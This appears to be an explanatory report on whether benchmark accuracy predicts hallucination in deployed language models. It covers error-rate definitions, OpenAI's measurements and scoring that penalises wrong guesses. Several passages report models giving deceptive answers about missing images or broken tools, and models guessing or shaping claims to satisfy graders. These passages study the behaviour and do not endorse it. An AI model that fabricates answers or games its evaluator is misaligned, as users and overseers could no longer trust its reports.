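# Whether benchmark accuracy predicts hallucination in deployed AI systems, and how to test a system for its setting

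## What benchmark accuracy and hallucination rates measure

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, from which it learns grammar, style and many facts, so it can answer questions without looking anything up. Some of its answers are false, and these tend to read as fluently as the true ones. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

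Researchers and companies compare models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand factual questions that each have an agreed answer. Leaderboards rank models by their scores, and most use accuracy, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Accuracy is the share of all questions asked that a model answers correctly. Buyers often read a high rank as a sign that a product will seldom state falsehoods in use. Whether they are right depends partly on what accuracy and hallucination rates count, and on whether anyone measured them on the product itself.

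### The model and the system around it

The model is one part of the system a buyer puts into use. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on GPT-5, the deployed system also includes the insurer's instructions, policy documents and safeguards, and its staff, who may or may not check the replies. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under one of its recitals, in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only with "the addition of further components, such as for example a user interface".

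Systems built on the same model can behave differently. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Benchmarks usually test the bare model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 factual questions to each model with no documents or tools, and told it beforehand that abstaining (declining to answer or saying that it does not know) was better than answering wrongly. A company's instructions may well discourage abstaining. A sales assistant told always to be helpful could abstain less than the same model did on the test, and the company would have to measure the difference.

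### False, or merely unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers two failures that need different checks. A statement can be false, as when a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, or it can lack support in the source the model was working from, as when a summary contains a detail that is not in the article. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how researchers first used the word for unsupported statements, then widened it to include factual errors as models grew more capable. Many researchers now use the terms factuality and faithfulness, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes as correctness against the world and adherence to the context.

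Whether an answer is true is separate from whether its source supports it. Suppose a hospital gives its AI assistant a leaflet with an out-of-date dose. If the assistant repeats that dose, the leaflet supports its answer, but the answer is false. If it gives the current dose from its training instead, the answer is true but unsupported. A test that compares answers with the leaflet would accept the outdated dose, which is dangerous, and reject the safe, current one.

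A citation to a real paper does not guarantee that the paper supports the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that claimed the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited a genuine paper with the correct details. The paper in fact requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

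*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction helps a developer identify which fault to fix, but it is less useful to a deployer, who usually cannot inspect the training data and whose customers get the same false answer either way.

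Researchers also disagree about whether replies that admit doubt count as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that only confident errors should be called hallucinations because, unlike "I don't know", they give the reader no warning. Its audit of 91 papers from five major conferences found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ simply because one team counted admissions of ignorance as failures and the other did not.

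### The same answers, three rates

Even with the definition settled, an evaluator has to choose what to count. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, and each response contains ten checkable claims. One response has a wrong answer and two further false claims that build on it. Three other responses have the right answer but one false supporting detail each.

- Per question, one answer in ten is wrong: 10%.
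- Per claim, six claims in a hundred are false: 6%.
- Per response, four responses in ten contain at least one falsehood: 40%.

Which figure matters depends on how people use the text. The 10% figure applies to a clerk who copies only the final answer, and the 40% figure to a lawyer who pastes the whole response into a letter.

The gap between per-claim and per-response error rates also appears in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both rates for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For o3, 12.7% of claims are incorrect, but 22.0% of responses contain at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures are almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.8%. The choice of unit can even change the order of two models. GPT-4o is slightly worse than o3 per claim (12.9%) and slightly better per response (20.6%). Those differences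 are small and may be noise, but a buyer who saw only one of the two rates would not know that the order was in doubt.

The denominator of a hallucination rate also matters. Fan and colleagues divide the number of false claims by the number of claims their software could extract and verify. The software extracts only claims that come with a reference, so the rate excludes uncited claims. For programming questions, where models rarely cite anything, the researchers judge each response as a whole. Their average across four subject areas therefore combines rates per claim with a rate per response.

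### Four outcomes and four numbers

Short-answer benchmarks avoid most of this trouble because each question calls for a single fact and only that fact is marked. The grader, a person or model, puts each answer into one of four classes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, where the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model can't be certain of the value without checking a source is an abstention.

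Graders have to make judgement calls about borderline replies. Jackson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention only if it gives no answer, so "I'm not sure, perhaps 28.0" would presumably count as wrong. Kim and colleagues would classify the same reply as expressed uncertainty.

Let c, p, w and a stand for the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained answers, and N for their sum, the number of questions asked. Four measures follow:

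- accuracy = c / N
- wrong-answer rate = w / N
- conditional hallucination rate = w / (p + w + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, calls the conditional rate simply the "hallucination rate".

Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 1,000 questions and gets 420 correct, 30 partly correct and 330 wrong, and abstains on 220. Its accuracy is 42% and its wrong-answer rate is 33%. It failed to answer 580 questions correctly, so its conditional hallucination rate is 330 / 580, or 57%. Its net score is 100 × (420 − 330) / 1,000, or 9.

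Of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 57% and a partial answer or an abstention to the rest. This does not mean that 57% of all its answers are false. Bang and colleagues divide by the number of questions that the model did not refuse, which gives the invented model a rate of 330 / 780, or 42%. The same 330 wrong answers can therefore be reported as 33%, 42% or 57%, depending on the denominator.

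### What accuracy guarantees

Accuracy and the wrong-answer rate do have one necessary connection. Every question ends in exactly one of the four outcomes, so

c + p + w + a = N.

Dividing by N and rearranging gives

wrong-answer rate = 1 − accuracy − p/N − a/N.

Neither p nor a can be negative. The wrong-answer rate therefore cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, and it reaches that ceiling only when the model never abstains and never gives a partial answer. For the invented model the ceiling is 58%. Where a model falls below its ceiling depends, apart from the usually small partly correct class, on how often it abstains, and accuracy carries no information about that. Three invented models with identical accuracy show how far apart they can be:

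| Invented model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 420 | 30 | 550 | 0 | 42% | 55% | 95% | −13 |
| Sometimes abstains | 420 | 30 | 330 | 220 | 42% | 33% | 57% | 9 |
| Often abstains | 420 | 30 | 50 | 500 | 42% | 5% | 9% | 37 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show a three-way tie.

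Real models differ about as widely. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported an abstention rate of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. Bang and colleagues tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, on short questions that they generated from Wikipedia. GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and refused 4%, which leaves about 43% wrong, close to the maximum of 47% that its accuracy allows. Llama answered 32% correctly and refused 57%, which leaves about 12% wrong, compared with a maximum of 68%. The more accurate model therefore gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy and wrong answers can also rise together from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

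The ceiling becomes useful when accuracy is very high. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, so it got at most 4.9% of the questions wrong, even if it never abstained. The benchmark's own answer key has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so scores in that region are hard to tell apart. A model with 95% accuracy is certain to have a lower wrong-answer rate than any model that gets more than 5% of the same questions wrong. At 42% accuracy, this is certain only in comparison with models that get more than 58% wrong.

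It also holds only when the questions, conditions, and grader are the same and results are counted per question. In the example of ten responses above, accuracy was 90%, but 40% of the responses contained a falsehood. Long answers can contain errors that a short-answer test doesn't cover.

### Order, level and harm

When people disagree about whether accuracy "predicts" hallucination in use, they may have different forecasts in mind.

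Someone choosing between two products needs to know whether the one with the higher benchmark score will make fewer false statements in use. This is uncertain, because a higher score may not carry over even to new questions of the same type, let alone to work such as handling insurance claims. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models examined in the report may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

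Someone deciding how many people to employ to check a system's output needs to know how many false statements to expect per thousand replies. A benchmark could rank systems correctly and still be far off on their error rates. If every system made three times as many errors in use as on the test, the ranking would stay the same, but a checking team sized from the test results would be far too small.

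A regulator or an insurer may care mostly about harm, which depends on the number of errors, whether anyone notices them in time, and how serious the consequences are if nobody does. Two assistants might each answer 3% of questions wrongly, with one handling questions about museum opening hours and the other about drug doses. Even a perfect forecast of their error rates would not show that the second could do more harm.

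## The view that better benchmark scores mean fewer false statements

People who use benchmark scores as a guide to hallucination are claiming that, of two models, the one with the higher scores will usually state fewer falsehoods in use. The evidence for this is a general pattern in benchmark results and a series of measurements that OpenAI made on ChatGPT conversations.

### One capability behind many scores

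Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even across skills as different as mathematics, coding and chart-reading. A statistician can therefore summarize each model's scores as a weighted average, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as one number can. This average is often called general capability.

To avoid a false statement, a model must have learned the fact in training or find a page that contains it and read the page correctly, then report the fact accurately. Many benchmarks test the same skills. If these skills all depend on one capability, a model that does better on tests should also do better for a customer, even when the tests look nothing like the customer's work. To refute this view, a critic has to show that truthfulness is at least partly a separate trait, not just that insurance claims differ from olympiad mathematics.

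OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, launched in December 2025, fit the argument. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) compares GPT-5.2 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers, with its predecessors on more than thirty measures, and it leads on all of them. Scores rose from 88.1% to 92.4% on graduate-level science questions and from 17.6% to 52.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The share of ChatGPT answers without errors also rose, from 91.2% to 93.9% with web search and from 87.3% to 88.0% without it.

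Benchmark scores and error rates both improved, but by very different amounts. The newer model solved three times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as its predecessor, but without search it still made errors in 12.0% of its answers, compared with 12.7% for the older model. Two models from one company are also weak evidence for a correlation, since OpenAI presumably worked on everything in the table between the two releases. A proper test would compare benchmark scores with error rates in real use across many models from several developers.

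On factuality tests, accuracy seems to fit the pattern, but the wrong-answer rate seems to fit it only partly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, gives SimpleQA results for seven models without web access. Among the four full-size models, wrong answers fall as accuracy rises, as the argument predicts. GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. The small models don't follow this trend. The smallest, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got only 11% right but also only 31% wrong, fewer than any full-size model, because it abstained on more than half of the questions.

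Some benchmarks track general progress better than others, and a benchmark can stop tracking it as it ages. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, is more than a year old, and OpenAI believes the best models are nearing the point where only noise separates their scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, have been "much more predictive" of gains on other tests that the company held back. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the Professional score rose from 51.8 to 64.7, while the score on HealthBench Consensus, an older variant, went from 95.6 to 95.5.

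### How OpenAI counted errors in ChatGPT

Testing the general-capability argument's prediction about real use requires counting errors on real requests. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 launch in August 2025. It had four models with web browsing answer prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, then identified the factual claims in each response and checked them for minor and major errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims with either kind of error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

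To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

This is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with the error rates the grader produced, which are as low as 4.5%. If the checked claims were typical, the true rates could differ noticeably from the published ones. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable, because a grader that misses one kind of error will tend to miss it in every model's answers.

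The table sets OpenAI's results on ChatGPT traffic beside the same models' accuracy on SimpleQA.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy, no web | Incorrect claims, ChatGPT | Responses with a major error, ChatGPT | Correct claims per response, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 54% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

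OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. It presents gpt-5-main, the faster model that handles most questions, as the successor to GPT-4o. The rate of incorrect claims fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and responses with a major error fell by 78%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the drops were 26% and 44%.

A model can also lower its count of bad responses by making fewer claims. This explains little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, since gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per response. It may explain part of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o, since gpt-5-main made about 13% fewer correct claims per response.

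This is good evidence that newer OpenAI models erred less in ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that benchmark scores would have revealed as much. The most accurate model on SimpleQA did have the fewest errors in use, and the least accurate had the highest rate of incorrect claims. But gpt-5-thinking and o3 were one point apart on SimpleQA, and o3 made incorrect claims almost three times as often. And o3 beat gpt-5-main by eight points on SimpleQA, yet it had nearly twice the share of responses with a major error. (SimpleQA ran without the web and ChatGPT with it, so a looser match is to be expected.)

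The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o fits this view poorly. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before it replies, and its accuracy on SimpleQA was ten points higher than GPT-4o's. In ChatGPT, however, the two models were nearly level on both error rates. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that, on one test without browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims in biographies contained errors, compared with under 7% for GPT-4o.

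Training aimed directly at reducing false statements, rather than better recall of facts, seems to be part of why gpt-5-thinking makes fewer of them than o3. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The effect shows in a test where evaluators removed the image of a chart and then asked about it. o3 gave deceptive responses, such as answering as though the image were there, 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When the browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%.

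A defender of benchmarks can reply that the reason for the correlation hardly matters to a buyer. If the companies that build the most capable models also train them hardest against hallucination, models with higher scores will make fewer false statements. That may well have happened at OpenAI. But the score would then be a sign of how recent a model is and how much care its developer took, and it would mislead buyers about any developer that worked on scores and neglected hallucination.

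### The same two models on LongFact and FActScore

SimpleQA questions each have one short factual answer, so a fairer comparison with ChatGPT would use benchmarks that require long answers, with browsing on. OpenAI ran two such benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's questions, written by a language model, call for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects such as people and places. FActScore's prompts call for biographies of notable people. In both, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. It listed the relevant factual claims in a response, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure.

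The benchmark rates below come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test, with browsing | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | o3 rate ÷ gpt-5-thinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 4.5% | 6.4 |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 5.1% | 6.4 |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| ChatGPT traffic | 4.5% | 12.7% | 2.8 |

In all three benchmark results, gpt-5-thinking was well ahead of o3, and it was also well ahead in ChatGPT. Someone who only had to choose between these two models would have chosen correctly from the benchmark results.

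Both models had higher hallucination rates in ChatGPT than on the benchmarks. The ChatGPT rate was between 4.5 and 6.4 times the benchmark rate for gpt-5-thinking, and between 2.2 and 2.8 times for o3. Because the ratios differed, a deployer could not have accurately predicted gpt-5-thinking's rate in ChatGPT by multiplying its benchmark rates by o3's ratios. That method would have forecast 2.0% to 2.2%, but the measured rate was 4.5%. The benchmarks also exaggerated the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, which was roughly sixfold on the tests and less than threefold in ChatGPT.

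Some of this gap may come from the grading. The ChatGPT grader counted minor errors as well as major ones, and its setup differed from that of the o3 grader, which could mark a claim as unsure. The gap may also come from the requests, since the web covers notable people's biographies well, while people ask ChatGPT about obscure products, local rules and their own half-remembered facts. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each difference contributes, and a deployer who compares a published benchmark rate with an in-house audit will have the same problem.

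Another result from these tests counts against using closed-book accuracy as the guide. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 22% of SimpleQA correctly, less than half of gpt-5-thinking's score. But with browsing on, its error rates on LongFact and FActScore were between 0.6% and 1.0%, practically the same as the larger model's.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has kept reporting on factual errors since August 2025, but it has changed what it reports, so the figures do not form a single series.

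For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. On the launch page, it reported 30% fewer errors than for GPT-5.1, with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum, and warned that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, more modestly described the model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. It also reported error rates below 1% with browsing in each of five areas, including law, tax and finance, and current news.

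The values behind that sentence appear in a news article by Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*. A short article is not the best authority for such numbers, though one of them, 8.8% of responses for GPT-5.1, agrees with OpenAI's launch page. By this account the results were as follows:

- GPT-5 Thinking: 1.1% of claims incorrect, 7.3% of responses with a major error.
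- GPT-5.1 Thinking: 1.5% and 8.8%.
- GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% and 5.8%.

GPT-5.1 was therefore a little worse than the model it replaced, so even within one company, newer models did not always make fewer errors. The first line also differs from OpenAI's August measurement of gpt-5-thinking, which found errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Four months later, the rate per claim was a quarter of that, while the rate per response had risen by half. Changes to the model could hardly explain both, so the prompts, the grader or the settings must have changed. Comparing the 4.5% in the first document with the 0.8% in the second would suggest that GPT-5.2 cut the error rate more than fivefold, but most of that difference comes from the change in measurement.

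GPT-5.2 provides a second counterexample. It beat GPT-5.1 on every measure in the launch table, but on the missing-image test it gave deceptive responses 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model prioritizing the format instruction over abstaining. With looser instructions, the rates were 54% for GPT-5.2 and 34.1% for GPT-5.1. Many business systems require strict formats because another program has to read the output.

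In 2026 OpenAI switched to harder prompts and reported mostly relative figures. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) describes two internal tests, one on higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and the other on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. With web access, GPT-5.3 Instant had 26.8% fewer hallucinations than earlier models on the first test and 22.5% fewer on the second. Without web access, the reductions were 19.7% and 9.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports further improvement in the successor model, with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

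The reasoning models also improved, but by less than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on flagged prompts, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model made more claims per response. If one model makes 10 claims per response with 5% false, and another makes 13 with 3.8% false, both average about half a false claim per response, so a reader who relies on the whole answer gains almost nothing from the second model.

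GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and OpenAI found it significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The gains were largest when the model had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be used as estimates of ordinary error rates.

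Flagged conversations also bias the comparison towards the newer model. Two models that each get 50 of the same 1,000 questions wrong are equally reliable. But if they have only 20 of those wrong answers in common, a test built from the 50 questions the older model got wrong will show 50 failures for the older model and 20 for the newer one, an apparent reduction of 60%. The real bias is surely smaller, since a model does not repeat every error when asked again, and the flagged conversations may come from models older than the one in the comparison. But it always favours the newer model, so none of the 2026 percentages measure the improvement an ordinary user would see.

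GPT-5.5's results were less favourable on prompts that represent ordinary use. OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The labels indicated more fabricated facts than with the previous model. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, which is plausible, and planned to investigate.

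### A test set by the developer

OpenAI chose the prompts, the grader and the models to compare, and it had a product to sell. How much of the evidence still holds if those choices favored its product?

The prompts are the hardest part to replace, because only OpenAI can draw a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but without them no outsider can repeat the count or check how representative the sample was. The LongFact and FActScore prompts are public, and OpenAI published its grading instructions, so anyone with access to the models can rerun those tests. However, those prompts don't come from real use.

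If OpenAI rewarded models during training with a grader similar to the one used to measure errors, a new model might learn to write claims that this kind of grader accepts, and its measured error rate would fall faster than its real one. OpenAI's description of the ChatGPT measurement doesn't show whether this happened. It would help if people who had no part in the training checked the claims, particularly those the grader passed.

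However, OpenAI also published many unflattering results. In its own figures, o3 was no better than GPT-4o in ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images more often than GPT-5.1 did, and GPT-5.5 barely reduced the share of flawed responses. A company that chose its tests purely for marketing would have left these out. The drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is also large and appears on both the public benchmarks and the private prompts, so the grader would have to be very biased to produce it without any real improvement.

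Every result here compares one OpenAI model with another, usually its direct predecessor. This limits the evidence more than any possible bias does. The results can help a buyer decide whether to upgrade, but they are little help in choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models differ in training, in how often they abstain and in the search tools around them. Buyers are most tempted to use a leaderboard as a shortcut when making that choice.

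Benchmark scores have the practical advantage of being available on the day a model is released. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on May 5, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced its replacement on August 6. A deployer who needs three months to audit a model in use may finish just as the vendor withdraws it. The scores are a reasonable starting point for a first shortlist and for an upgrade within one model family.

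## The view that tests should penalise wrong guesses

Some researchers who distrust accuracy scores would keep the benchmarks but score them differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The company released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the article in April 2026.

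Proponents of this view trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of its training text, and it ends up inventing facts that it has seen too rarely to learn. In the second, further training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models largely by accuracy, and a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. On this view, a high score is a poor sign of truthfulness, but it could become a good one if tests penalised wrong guesses.

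### From writing statements to judging them

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations. To show that they are not the only cause, Kalai and colleagues assume the training text has no errors and ask whether a model would still write falsehoods.

Their method is to compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is to read a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the kind of text the model trained on, so they are all valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

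error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could still improve its predictions just by scaling all those probabilities up or down.

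The factor of two arises from each of the judge's two possible mistakes. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's 1/(2|E|) share of the judging test. The judge may also reject valid statements. Suppose these make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 30% of its probability to everything the judge rejects. If valid statements are few compared with errors, little of this 30% can fall on them, since each rejected statement gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it therefore falls on errors, which is again about twice the 15%.

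The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose that a sentence always ends in a person's date of birth, but this person is not in the training sample, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date when used as a judge. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate in judging is 50%. The calibration gap is zero because the model accepts no dates. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. When the model completes the sentence itself, it gets the date wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

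If the model always wrote "I don't know" instead, it would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, and the resulting calibration gap of 100% would make the bound negative. A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but it would no longer imitate its training text.

### Facts that appear only once

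Kalai and colleagues get a more concrete result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, which they call the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

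The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model has read 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further statements would concern people who have not appeared before. The model has no information about those birthdays, so if it states dates as often as real text does, it has to invent about one in five.

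With N training examples, a singleton rate sr and at least |E| possible wrong answers to each question, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the correction for sample size lowers the bound from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, but only to about 19% with a billion.

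The result gives only a minimum error rate, so a model can still make many errors when the singleton rate is low. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

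Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models they could fully control. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also trained T5-small, an older, much smaller language model, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%, as expected from the calibration term. However, late repetition raised the rate in two GPT-2 models, and only early repetition lowered it. These results are decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but they come from artificial facts and tiny models. The two reviewers, listed as A.K.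 of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be two of the researchers who proposed the theory.

### Why the theorems set no minimum for products

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, that the number of plausible replies is finite, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. The singleton result also assumes that each fact is random, unrelated to the others and written in only one way. Some of these simplifications are harmless. For example, real training data contains errors, but this should only raise the hallucination rate.

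Calibration is the assumption that matters most to a buyer, because it describes a model fresh from pretraining, while every commercial assistant has been trained further, which can change how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues say that a model trained further should be poorly calibrated in their sense, since it should not hallucinate. OpenAI's 2025 preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

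The theorems explain where hallucinations come from, but they do not set a minimum rate for ChatGPT or any other product. They also give some reason to expect that a more capable model will not always be more truthful. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

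### The chance of being right that justifies an answer

Under ordinary marking, a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong on average, and its accuracy would be higher than if it had abstained.

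Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The traditional remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. Let a wrong answer lose L points, with a correct answer still worth 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then

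p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, so when p > (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

Answering has a higher expected score than not answering when the chance of being right is above the threshold t. The table lists t for three penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

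| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score at an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 1 or 3 the model should answer, and with a penalty of 9 it should abstain. An evaluator who starts from a threshold can find the penalty from L = t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which is a slip for 3.)

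A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they found it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, for example, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

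### Telling the model how its answers will be marked

Some hallucination benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, for instance, takes off a point for each one. Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty. They want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many accuracy tests reward guessing.

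On this view, a question is "open rubric" if the model can see how its answer will be marked, and "closed rubric" if it can't. Under a closed rubric, a model that rarely abstains and one that often does may both be reasonable, because neither can see the penalty for a mistake. Under an open rubric, the evaluator can check whether a model guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstains when they do.

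On SimpleQA with a closed rubric, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt instead told both models that only correct answers count and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

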